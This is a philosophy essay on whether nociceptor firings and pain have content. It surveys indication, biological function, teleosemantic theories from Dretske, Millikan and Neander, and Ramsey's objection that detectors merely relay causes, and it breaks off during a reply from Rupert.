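# Signals, Functions and Content: Whether Pain and Other Internal States Are About Anything

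## What it means to indicate, to have a function and to be about something

In the philosophy of mind, a state has *content* when it is about something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and the desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Over the past forty years, many philosophers have tried to explain content in terms that biology uses, chiefly correlation and function. They hoped to start by explaining how states much simpler than beliefs, such as the firing of a nerve or the bending of a metal strip in a thermostat, could be about anything. Pain is a hard case for these accounts. It often accompanies bodily injury, but philosophers disagree over whether it is about injury, about what to do, or about nothing.

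When someone touches a hot pan, nerve endings called nociceptors, which respond to harmful heat, pressure and chemicals, begin to fire in the skin. The hand jerks back, and the person feels pain. The firing, the movement and the pain all happen more often when skin is being damaged than when it is not. That correlation alone does not make any of them *about* the damage. If it did, the jerk of the hand would be about damage just as much as the pain is, and few people would accept that.

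### Natural signs and indication

Smoke is a sign of fire without anyone having arranged it. Fire produces smoke, so an observer who knows this can learn of the fire from the smoke. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957), the classic treatment of such signs, uses the example of measles. If a child's spots mean measles in this sense, the child has measles, so a doctor who says that they mean measles cannot go on to say that the child doesn't have it. Grice called this *natural* meaning and contrasted it with three rings on a bus bell, which mean that the bus is full. Someone who says this can add that the bus isn't full and that the conductor has made a mistake. The rings also differ from the spots in that we can put what they mean in quotation marks, as "the bus is full".

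Grice explained the bell's kind of meaning by people's intentions. Roughly, someone means something by a signal when they intend it to produce a belief, or some other effect, in an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. Grice denied that a photograph of a man's wife with a lover means anything in this sense when I show it to him, because it would have had the same effect if he had found it by accident. If I draw him the scene instead, the drawing does mean something, since he has to take me to be telling him something. This account may well be right about conductors and drawings, but it doesn't help with a nociceptor, which has no intentions. If the firing of a nerve can be wrong in anything like the way the bell can, the possibility of error must have another source.

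Natural meaning also requires a stricter connection than most natural signs have. Smoke is a sign of fire even though stage machines make smoke without fire. *Indication* is a looser relation. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, says that a state A indicates a condition B if B is more probable given A than it is otherwise. This relation needs no user or purpose, but the connection must be reliable. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of a person who happens to dial a friend whenever a stranger across town dials someone else. If this is pure coincidence, the ringing of one phone carries no information about the other call, however many times the calls match.

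"Indicate" also has a stricter use. In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) takes indication in Dretske's later work to be a dependency so tight that if a state indicates fire, there is a fire, and "misindication" makes no sense. Martínez reads the same work as offering the probabilistic notion, which is more useful for nerves because hardly any nerve fires only when one particular condition holds. Smoke cannot be wrong on either reading. If a stage machine fills a theatre with smoke and someone calls the fire brigade, the caller has made the mistake.

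### How much a noisy detector indicates

Some invented numbers make the point exact. Damage is present in 1% of moments. A detector fires in 95% of the moments when there is damage, and in 5% of the moments when there is none. Over 10,000 moments this gives:

| | Detector fires | Detector silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No damage | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

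Of the 590 firings, 95 coincide with damage. In the form of Bayes' theorem:

P(damage | firing) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

So a firing raises the probability of damage from 1% to about 16%. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, measures such a change by the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Here that is log₂(0.161/0.01), or about 4 bits, where each bit is one doubling of the probability. Silence lowers the probability of damage to about 0.05%, a change of about minus 4.2 bits. The average over all moments is far smaller, about 0.04 bits, because most moments are uneventful and the detector's silence in them only slightly raises the already high probability that there is no damage.

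But 84% of the firings happen when there is no damage, so the probability of damage after a firing is only 16%. Scarantino distinguishes how much a signal raises a probability from how high the probability then is. This detector does well by the first measure and badly by the second. It might still be worth having if ignoring a burn harms an animal much more than flinching needlessly.

Dretske's notion of information, set out in a book of 1981, would not allow that the detector carries the information that there is damage at all. A signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal and whatever the receiver already knows, the probability of its being so is 1, and without the signal it is less than 1. Sixteen per cent will not do, and neither will ninety-nine. Dretske had three reasons for being so strict:

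- Suppose that 0.9 were enough. A signal could then make each of two conditions 0.91 probable, and so carry the information that each holds, without carrying the information that both do, since the probability of the pair might fall below 0.9.
- Information should survive copying. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. Dretske called this the xerox principle. With links of 0.91 the end-to-end probability can drop below 0.9, so that information disappears somewhere along a chain in which no single link has lost it.
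- Any threshold short of 1 would be arbitrary, and would cut information off from knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

These are good reasons if the aim is to explain knowledge, which was a large part of Dretske's aim. But the definition seems much too demanding as an account of signals in animals. Suppes's central objection in *Probability and information* is to the requirement of probability 1, though he did not think the objection fatal to the larger project. Scarantino makes the same objection using the example of a doorbell. Dretske could treat some sources of error, such as broken wires, as background conditions to be taken for granted. But on many streets children regularly ring and run away, and there a ringing bell does not make it certain that a visitor is at the door.

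Scarantino drops the threshold. On his account, a signal carries information about a condition whenever it changes that condition's probability, relative to some body of background data. This removes the worry about arbitrary cut-offs, but the xerox principle still fails. When a fair die is rolled, learning that it shows 1 or 2 raises the probability that it shows 2 or 3 from a third to a half. Learning that it shows 2 or 3 raises the probability that it shows 3 or 4 by the same amount. But learning that it shows 1 or 2 rules out 3 or 4 altogether. So where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, one cannot assume without checking that the last cell in the line indicates whatever the first one did.

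Loosening the notion does not make error possible either. Dretske held that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. On the probabilistic view, a firing can occur without damage, but the firing is not false. It raised the probability of damage exactly as much as the other 589 did. Calling the 495 firings "false alarms" assumes that the detector is *for* detecting damage, which no probability in the table establishes. The same firings also raise the probability of heat and of contact with pans.

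### What the heart is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Both effects are useful, since doctors can listen to the noise, but as Martínez observes, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, while one that pumped well in silence would have nothing wrong with it, even though doctors couldn't listen to it. Function in this sense sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet, which correlation alone does not. There are two main accounts of where this standard comes from.

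On one account, pumping is the heart's function because of what hearts did in the past. A trait's *selected function* is what it did that explains why natural selection, or some similar process, kept it. Larry Wright gave the first developed version of this account in the 1970s. He held that a thing's function is an effect of it that explains why the thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this is too loose. If a man grips a live pole and the current prevents him from letting go, the flow of electricity through him is an effect of his grip that explains why he is still holding on, but it is hardly the grip's function. Later writers therefore built selection into the definition. On Karen Neander's version, a body part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce,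 and so led selection to favour the genes for that part. Some add that only recent selection counts, since penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that were once for flying.

On the rival account, a trait's *current function* is what it now contributes to the organism that has it, whatever its history. Casser, in *The Function of Pain*, illustrates the difference with the heart. Saying that hearts are for pumping may explain why hearts exist, or how they keep organisms alive today. The heart has the same function on both accounts, but other traits may not, because a trait that selection kept for one job may later take on another.

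The choice between these accounts matters to anyone who wants function to explain error. The historical account easily explains malfunction. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because secreting it is why such glands persisted. I think the present-day account has more trouble with a heart that has stopped. The heart contributes nothing now, so defenders of the account need to appeal to what hearts of that kind usually contribute. Perhaps they can, but then the standard for malfunction no longer comes from the individual heart alone.

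Something whose job is to indicate has an *indicator function*, in whichever sense of function one prefers. The metal strip in a thermostat is there because it bends with the temperature of the room, and if it sticks at 20 degrees on a freezing night, it has failed at its job. Likewise, if a nociceptor has the function of indicating damage, then a firing without damage is a false alarm, and not merely one of the 495. Dretske went on to argue that a state gets its content from its indicator function.

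### Being wrong

Having a function does not by itself give a state content, so moving from one to the other takes an argument. A failing heart does not perform its function, but it is not mistaken about anything. A state with content has *correctness conditions*, conditions under which it is accurate, and it *misrepresents* when they do not hold. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person sees crumpled paper blowing down a street from the corner of their eye, and it looks like a cat. The person's brain state is aimed at the paper on this occasion but represents it as a cat, so the person is in error. If the state did not represent the paper as anything, the brain would have reacted to the paper without any error.

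This covers states with *descriptive* content, which represents how things are and can be true or false. Other states may have *directive* content, which specifies what to do. The command "Keep your weight off that ankle" cannot be false, but it can go unsatisfied if the listener walks on the ankle. Martínez adds that it can also be a bad command, one that nobody should obey. Theorists of content generally want to allow for these failings too. Directive content matters for pain in particular, because a state that directed its owner to protect a burnt hand would have content without describing the burn.

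It also seems to matter what uses the state. The rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age, but a few years of drought or fire can leave the count short, and a forester who relies on the rings will then get the age wrong. No part of the tree, however, ever used the rings to tell its age. Many theorists conclude that a *representation* must be a representation for something, meaning that some part of the system must use the state because of what it is about.

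### From the skin to the feeling

Many parts of the nervous system might use the signals that nociceptors send. In Casser's summary, nociceptors convert the energy of a harmful stimulus into electrical impulses, which travel to the spinal cord and then to the brain. There they pass through the reticular formation in the brainstem and continue by several pathways to the limbic system and the cortex. The result is usually pain, though the brain and spinal cord can damp or amplify the signals.

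*Nociception* is the nervous system's handling of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose terminology most clinicians and researchers follow, defines it as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli". On the face of it, this definition requires only that the neural process indicate noxious stimuli, even though "encoding" sounds like a word for content.

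Pain is the experience, though ordinary usage also treats a pain as something in the hand or the knee. A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* shows that usage leans towards the experience. Suppose John has an excruciating feeling in his thigh, and that his pain just is some physical condition of the thigh. Then if he had the feeling without the condition, as people do with phantom limbs, he would have no pain. And if he had the condition but a perfect painkiller had removed the feeling, he would still be in pain. Both results seem wrong.

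The IASP's current definition, adopted in 2020, supports the same view. It defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience "associated with, or resembling that associated with, actual or ...". The accompanying notes add that pain and nociception are different phenomena, and that one cannot infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons.

*The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the task force arrived at this wording. The 1979 definition had covered experiences "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to require speech. An early draft replaced the phrase with "perceived as such damage". The task force dropped it after critics, among them the philosopher Murat Aydede, warned that it might exclude newborn babies, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals, the groups that the revision was meant to include.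 Defining pain as an experience in which one perceives damage would also have made pain about damage by definition, and so settled a philosophical dispute. The terms "associated with" and "resembling" leave that dispute open, whether or not the task force had it in mind.

Cohen, Weisman and Quintner (2026), in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the definition ties pain to tissue damage but then drops the connection by using the word "resembling". If a patient is sure that something in her back is damaged but her doctor finds nothing, the definition gives them no way to settle whether she is in pain. Cohen and colleagues would instead link pain to nociception, defined broadly to include the immune system as well as the nerves, and they hold that nociception is necessary but not sufficient for pain. Their proposal puts the clinician's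 finding above the patient's word, which the IASP has always resisted. It would change what pain goes along with, but it would not show that pain is about either nociception or damage, for the same reason that the arm's jerk is not about the hot pan.

### Two questions about one state

We can ask two questions about a nociceptor or a pain: what would give it its particular content, and what would make it a representation at all. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, uses a compass to separate them. The needle's position carries the content that north is in a certain direction because that position depends on magnetic north. The compass is a representation because somebody consults the needle to find out which way they are facing. A person could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing what anyone uses a compass for.

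The question of *status* is what makes a state a representation at all, and the question of *content* is what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Ramsey complains that theorists tend to answer the question about content and assume they have also answered the one about status. He returned to this complaint in *Untangling two questions about mental representation* (2016), where he suggested that some theories that seem to be rivals actually answer different questions. Martínez notes that some theorists, including Nicholas Shea, think status and content can't be explained separately and that both have to be tackled together.

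A compass clearly counts as a representation because a person reads it, but no one inside a nervous system reads its states. Anyone who calls a neural state a representation therefore has to explain what the state does there that amounts to representing. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. We could know exactly how much a nociceptor's firing raises the probability of damage, and the whole history of its selection, and still not know whether the spinal cord uses the firing as a stand-in for damage or simply reacts to it, as a kettle reacts to heat.

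## The view that a function to indicate gives a state content

*Teleosemantic* theories derive content from function. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander each developed one, hoping to show that a state inside an animal can be wrong about something just by having the right kind of function, even though nobody interprets it. The case for their approach begins with the failure of a simpler theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it.

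### The disjunction problem

Suppose that a state represents a condition if and only if that condition always causes it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat. Cats usually cause beliefs of this type, so we want to say that she is mistaken this time. But under this theory, beliefs of this type can't mean "cat", because a fox has caused one. They must mean something like "cat or small fox", which makes Joan's belief true. Any other misleading cause of a state would likewise become part of what the state means.

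This is an instance of what philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". On the simple theory, the noisy damage detector described earlier never gives a false alarm, because its firing means "damage, or a warm pan, or a knock, or anything else that sets it off". The problem also arises without mistakes. Mick's talk about his childhood dog may remind Scott, correctly, of his own childhood cat, but nobody would conclude that Scott's thought is about cats or talk of dogs.

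An obvious repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, and Michael Tye later applied a definition of this kind to pain. But the definition then needs a way to identify good conditions without just listing those in which the state gets things right. The state's function can provide one. If a state is supposed to indicate cats, it fails when a fox triggers it, however often foxes do so. This approach treats error as a malfunction in something whose function is to carry information, and *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes it as the most popular answer to the problem.

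### Dretske's account of recruitment

The view depends on its account of where functions to indicate come from. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that a state acquires such a function when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the proposal using a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a lever brings food, here only while a light is on.

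1. At the start, some state inside the rat, C, occurs when the light is on. C therefore indicates the light, but it doesn't make the rat press anything.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing the lever in the dark brings nothing.
3. With repetition, C begins to cause the pressing. Dretske's word for this is that C is "recruited". If the food had not depended on the light, training would not have connected C to the lever.
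4. C now has the function of indicating the light, because indicating the light is what got it the job. For Dretske, that makes C a representation that the light is on.
5. If a reflection off the experimenter's watch later sets C off in the dark, C has failed at its job, and it misrepresents the light as on.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that C causes the pressing *because of* what it indicates. Dretske supported this claim by distinguishing what triggers a process from what explains how its parts came to be connected. Suppose a friend's garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the current drives the motor. That fully explains why the door opened, but it doesn't explain why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house. Then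 the connection exists partly because the strip indicates the temperature.

The friend has beliefs and desires, so the garage door can't show how content arises where there was none before. The rat can, if Dretske is right, because conditioning connected C to the lever without anything in the rat having to understand what C indicated. This is an advance on correlation alone, because it makes what a state indicates part of the explanation of what the animal does. Beliefs, in the phrase Dretske borrowed, are maps "by means of which we steer", whereas tree rings don't guide anything a tree does.

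Lockery and Stich asked whether nervous systems contain anything that fits this description. Neuroscientists had long known of cells whose activity correlates with touch or sight, and of regions that produce a blink or a twitch when stimulated, but in 1989 they knew little about how reward connects the two. They knew more about Pavlovian conditioning, in which one stimulus comes to stand in for another. Lockery and Stich thought those findings suited Dretske's sketch well, and doubted only that the sketch was a good model of human belief.

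Stich objected that even in the rat, C indicates more than the light. It also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch, that pressing the lever will produce a pellet of Rat Chow, that pressing it will produce food, and that the city's power grid is working. The power grid is easy to exclude, but the food is not, since the connection between light and food is the reason C was worth recruiting. In Stich's less artificial example, a dog called Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears his owner fumbling with the door lock, because the owner fumbles when drunk and beats him when drunk. Fido's state might have the function of indicating the sound, the drunkenness or the coming beating. Stich had no idea how to choose among these, and Dretske had given no analysis of function that would settle the question.

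### The magnetic bacteria

Dretske had discussed a form of this difficulty in 1986, with what is still the standard example. Some ocean bacteria thrive only where there is little or no oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In northern waters the field slopes downwards, so a bacterium that follows its magnetosomes swims down, away from the oxygen near the surface and into the sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium can follow its magnetosomes up towards the oxygen and die.

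Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", a case of error that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, and the doomed bacterium seems to be one. But whether it made a mistake depends on what its magnetosomes have the function of indicating. They failed if their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which the bar magnet really did change. In that case the bacterium was unlucky rather than mistaken. The history of selection doesn't obviously settle which function they have, since magnetosomes led earlier bacteria to the sediment by lining up with the local field.

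The general problem of *distal content* is to explain why a state should represent something far back in the chain of conditions that leads to it, rather than something nearer. People plainly do represent distant things. Someone who sees a chair across the room and walks over to sit on it has seen a chair, not a stream of light or a pattern of activity in their retinas.

Giving the bacterium a second detector would not help. If it could also find the sediment by the dimness of the light, its state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same distal condition, so that no fixed list of nearer conditions would cover them all. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, when the list is complete. He thought Dretske might appeal to the ways a creature *could*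 have learned, but wasn't sure this would work. I think a worse consequence is that senses which work without learning could never be mistaken, and these presumably include much of the system behind a newborn's pain. In 1988 Dretske seems to have kept the learning requirement only for the kind of content that explains behaviour, which left him without an answer for innate senses.

### Millikan and what a signal's user needs

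Millikan would count the bacterium as mistaken, because she takes a signal's content to depend on what the signal is used for. On her view, every representation has a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way its ancestors did. The consumer here is the part of the bacterium that swims, and following the magnetic pull helps it only if the sediment lies in that direction.

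Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses help protect them from leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so that is what the calls mean. The second call would still mean "eagle" if the callers also gave it when they saw fast-moving clouds or low aeroplanes, because looking up protects a monkey from eagles but doesn't help when the cause is a cloud. In general, if a consumer responds to a signal with behaviour that has a purpose, the signal's content is the condition under which the behaviour achieves that purpose. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements.

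The theory gives an attractive answer to the question of who reads a signal inside a nervous system. If reading required a further thought, that thought would need a content of its own, and so would the thought that interpreted it. Papineau stops this regress by treating interpretation as action. A monkey that looks up has taken the call to mean an eagle, whether or not it thinks about eagles. A spinal cord can act on a signal too, and it doesn't have to think to do so. (Tyler Burge believes that theories of this kind find representation in far too many places.)

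Millikan also explains how signals can differ systematically in content. The direction and length of the run in a honeybee's waggle dance vary with the direction and distance of nectar. Other bees use the dance to guide their flight, and they find nectar only if the dance matches the nectar's location. The rule that pairs dances with locations gives the content of each possible dance, including dances no bee has yet performed.

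An alarm call could just as well mean "look up!". Millikan holds that some signals are both descriptive and directive. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most of the debate has been about descriptive content, and philosophers have done less to explain what would make a state a command.

The appeal to success has its own problems, because an animal's success depends on many conditions. A frog needs oxygen and gravity to catch a fly, but its visual state surely doesn't represent them. Defenders of Millikan reply that content includes only conditions specific to the signal, and oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs. The conditions that make a particular catch worthwhile are harder to exclude. An infected fly does the frog no good, nor does a healthy fly with a crow beside it. Neander objected that the state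 would then have to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answered that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing a state with such specific content only if it were sensitive to signs of infection and of crows, which it isn't. That seems reasonable, but it uses facts about the system that produces the state to settle the content, and it is not clear how well this fits her original theory.

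### Neander and what the producer responds to

Neander's account of content starts with the system that produces the state. She argues that a visual system can have the function of *responding* to something, meaning that selection favoured it for changing state when that thing acted on it. On her view, if selection favoured a system for going into a certain state in response to red, that state represents red.

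This needs a further condition, since red things affect the eye by way of light, and the system responds to the light as well. In outline, Neander's definition is that a sensory state R represents a condition, and not some nearer cause, if:

- selection favoured the system for producing R in response to that condition, and
- if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer cause, this was because responding to the nearer cause was a means to responding to the condition, and not the other way round.

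The eye responds to light in order to respond to objects, not the other way round, so the state represents the object. Critics have questioned whether this second clause is consistent with the idea behind the first, and whether only causes matter. Some visual cues to distance, for example, correlate with distance without being caused by it.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, an objection to Millikan, shows how far apart the two theories are. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy being in the state, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them out of the valley at dawn, when predators called snorf hunt there, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf this way. Pietroski finds this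 incredible, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag in the middle.

Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a theory has to allow animals to represent properties that can't act on their senses. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, since it can't see that something is nutritious. Neander's theory gives the answer Pietroski wanted, because the mutation made the kimu respond to red, and selection could not have favoured a sensitivity to snorf that they never had.

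### A frog with three candidates for one content

The most familiar example is the frog, which darts out its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past in the right way. In the frog's usual surroundings, such things are often flies, which it eats. On Neander's theory, the state that triggers the tongue means that something small, dark and moving is there, because the visual system responds to these features. On Millikan's theory, it means that frog food is there, because the prey-catching system can feed the frog only if there is food to catch. Martínez has argued that it means something like "there's a fly", because the natural kind *fly* explains why smallness, darkness and nutritiousness so often occur together.

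These are not three ways of putting one thing, because they disagree about when the frog has made a mistake:

| What sets off the state | "Small, dark, moving thing" (Neander) | "Fly" (Martínez) | "Frog food" (Millikan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An edible beetle | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |
| A dark pellet rolled past | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
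| An experimenter's hand | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

The last row comes from frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain. These frogs will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Neander's theory therefore allows for error, but less often than the other theories do, since a healthy frog that fills its stomach with pellets does not count as misperceiving anything.

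Fodor thought such cases were fatal to the whole approach. If all the flies in a pond are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa, then snapping at one is exactly as useful to a frog as snapping at the other. Nothing in the frog's evolutionary history would favour either description of the function. And if the content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained content in natural terms.

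The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that selection is sensitive to causes. It favoured hearts *for* pumping and not for thumping, though the two always go together. This answers Fodor's version of the problem well, but it doesn't settle the frog's case. The frog's ancestors got fed by detecting small dark things, and the small dark things fed them because they were nutritious. Both facts helped cause the system to be selected, so neither is a by-product like the thump.

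Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates two sources of indeterminacy. One is that the causal chain from the prey to the nerve has many links, such as the light that reaches the retina. The other is that the prey has many properties, including its size, species and food value. Artiga thinks that Millikan can exclude the light, because catching a pattern of light doesn't feed the animal, but that she can't choose among the prey's properties. Saying that the state represents all of them would not help, because no biologist would credit an insect with a state that means "small, black, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito".

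Artiga proposes that a state represents whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur together. His example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire only when a small target moves across the right part of its view. If we assume for simplicity that the dragonfly hunts only mosquitoes, then on his proposal the neurons represent a mosquito, because being a mosquito explains why the target is both small and nutritious, while being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious.

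It is hard to know what content this test would assign to pain. A nerve ending that responded only to heat would seem to represent heat, because the heat of a pan explains the danger to a hand touching it, and the danger doesn't explain the heat. But many nociceptors respond to heat, pressure and chemicals. The feature these stimuli share is the threat to tissue, and on a given occasion that threat doesn't explain why any of them is present.

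Some philosophers accept the indeterminacy. Bergman holds that the frog's case resembles ordinary vagueness and that there is good reason to think the problem won't extend to human beliefs. That may be right for a frog, and perhaps it matters little if the question has no answer there. It matters more for pain, because much of the dispute over whether pain misrepresents depends on which content the state has. If a hot pan causes pain before it burns the skin, the pain is accurate if it means "harmful heat" or "threat of damage", but false if it means "damage". We can't work out how often pain is mistaken from a theory that doesn't determine which of these it means.

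### Whether selection favours reliable indicators

In 1992 Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that reliable correlation and biological function do not combine to produce representation in the way that Dretske needed. This objection is more basic than the one about choosing among contents. A good reason to accept it is that selection favours whatever increases fitness, and an unreliable signal can increase fitness a great deal.

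Compare the noisy detector, which is a jumpy one, with a more cautious detector that fires in 60% of the moments with damage but in only 0.1% of those without. Over the same 10,000 moments, the results are roughly these:

| | Jumpy detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Damage detected | 95 | 60 |
| Damage missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 495 | 10 |
| Firings that coincide with damage | 16% | 86% |

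Suppose that every firing makes the animal flinch, and that a flinch always prevents the injury. The jumpy detector then causes 520 more flinches and prevents 35 more injuries. It is the better detector if an injury does more than about 15 times as much harm as a flinch (520/35 ≈ 14.9). That is easy to believe for burns and bites, and selection would then favour the jumpy detector even though it is wrong five times out of six.

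Nanay calls this the "better safe than sorry" argument, and generalises it using Godfrey-Smith's distinction between two kinds of reliability. A state's *Cartesian* reliability is how often the condition holds when the state occurs, and its *Jamesian* reliability is how often the state occurs when the condition holds. The jumpy detector has 16% Cartesian and 95% Jamesian reliability, while the cautious detector has 86% and 60%. Animals often have to give up some of one kind of reliability to gain more of the other.

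Dretske's demand for certainty amounts to perfect Cartesian reliability, at least under suitable background conditions, which is hard to reconcile with selection. A mechanism can be selected for indicating predators only if its states did indicate predators, and on the strict definition they did so only if there were no false alarms throughout the period of selection. Fodor doubted that this happens often enough to matter. Dretske could attribute the false alarms to unsuitable conditions, but he would then have to say which conditions are suitable without assuming what the state represents.

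Stich found a related problem, which is that under this definition, what a state indicates depends on where the animal is. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and viceroy butterflies look just like them. A bird's internal state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but where viceroys are common it indicates only that the butterfly is one or the other. Stich imagines a region with many viceroys at one end and none at the other, and sees no principled way to say at what point the bird's state stops indicating monarchs. So it is unclear whether a bird in the middle that avoids a rare viceroy has made a mistake.

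Loosening the definition creates a different problem. If indicating damage only means making it more probable, the jumpy detector does indicate damage, and selection could well have favoured it for that. But its false alarms raise that probability as much as its other firings do. The false alarms therefore also perform the function of indicating, and error can no longer be explained as a failure to perform it. To restore that explanation, one has to add that the detector is supposed to fire *when there is damage*, and not just in a way that correlates with damage.

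Papineau in effect makes that addition when he replies to worries about unreliable signals. He supposes that vervets give the eagle call at the slightest provocation, so that nearly all the calls are false. The call's function would still be to get monkeys out of the way of eagles, because a function is a beneficial effect and false alarms benefit no one. He compares the call to sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2014) makes the same case for the cockroach, whose neurons trigger an escape far more often than a predator is present. Selection could still favour this response as long as a predator was there often enough.

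I think this reply succeeds, but it defends Millikan's kind of theory better than Dretske's. It bases the standard of correctness on what helped the consumer on the occasions that counted, not on how well the signal correlated with predators overall. Millikan goes further and denies that any system can have the function of producing a correlation. Her visual system can't have the job of ensuring that other people's visual systems respond only to red, so a correlation across all of them is at most a side effect of each one working properly, as the heart's thump is a side effect of pumping. Neander avoids this objection, since one visual system can respond to red on one occasion.

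Nanay's own conclusion is more limited, since he thinks correct representation does give an advantage when it directly guides action, though not in every case. But the jumpy detector also guides action directly, and its accuracy is worth having only if it doesn't lead to too many missed injuries.

On these theories, an animal's state can therefore be false most of the time, but it is much harder for them to allow that a state has *always* been false. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers this a serious objection. She suggests that perhaps nothing is really coloured, and our experiences of colour misrepresent objects in the same way every time. If content comes from past success, the experience of a red tomato could not then be about redness, because a tomato's being red would never have helped anyone. Injuries, however,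 do exist, and animals that protected them have often done better for it, so there is at least the history these theories need for pain to be about damage.

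## The view that indicating, even as a function, is not enough

Some philosophers would deny that a nociceptor's firing is about damage even if the nociceptor had exactly the history that Dretske or Millikan requires. William Ramsey argues that such a state may only relay a cause. Tyler Burge argues that it registers a stimulus without representing anything, and that usefulness is the wrong standard for accuracy. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that no combination of co-variation and selection amounts to content.

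### The firing pin

In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) introduces Ramsey's job description challenge with the example of a kidney specialist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. When we ask how, the specialist describes nephrons and hormones. That may be a good explanation of filtering, but it gives us no reason to call anything in a kidney a representation. Ramsey thinks many explanations in cognitive science are like this.

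According to Sprevak's (2011) *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey requires a mental representation to have content that doesn't depend on an interpreter, and to interact causally with other states of the system. Its content must also be relevant to how the system works, or at least to our best explanation of how it works. Ramsey's argument relies mostly on this last requirement. If we can explain everything a state does without mentioning what it is about, we might as well call it just a cause.

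Ramsey mainly argues against treating *receptors* as representations. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a receptor as something "set up to be set off by a stimulus". Neuroscientists call some cells in the visual cortex edge detectors because edges reliably make them fire, and often say that these cells represent edges. Reliable causation can't be enough for representation, or smoke would represent fire. Ramsey therefore considers Dretske's stricter account, in which the system must also use the receptor *because* it responds to that stimulus.

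A gun's firing pin meets this stricter condition. Pulling the trigger reliably drives the pin forward, the pin sets off the round, and gunsmiths put it there because it connects the trigger to the round. Yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. Similarly, the infrared sensor in an automatic tap does the job of the handle on an ordinary tap, and saying that the sensor has "recognised" a pair of hands explains nothing more about how the water comes on.

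Ramsey also describes someone who plants a tree where it will give shade at a certain time of day. The shadow depends on the sun's position, and the gardener uses this dependency to keep cool, not to find out where the sun is. Another person could use the same shadow as a sundial. So a system can exploit a dependency without using it as a source of information. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey concludes that many of the states that neuroscientists call representations are really "relay circuits". A nociceptor would then be a relay between a hot pan and the hand that jerks away from it.

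### Whether detectors do more than relay

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and Mental Representation*, replies that part of this reasoning would rule out the concepts of every science except fundamental physics. Ramsey objects that causation and co-variation occur everywhere, including in thermostats and immune systems, where nobody is tempted to speak of representation. But electrostatic forces occur everywhere too, and biologists rightly use them to explain how DNA works. Rupert admits that this doesn't answer Ramsey's deeper worry that co-variation does the same thing in a brain as in a gun.

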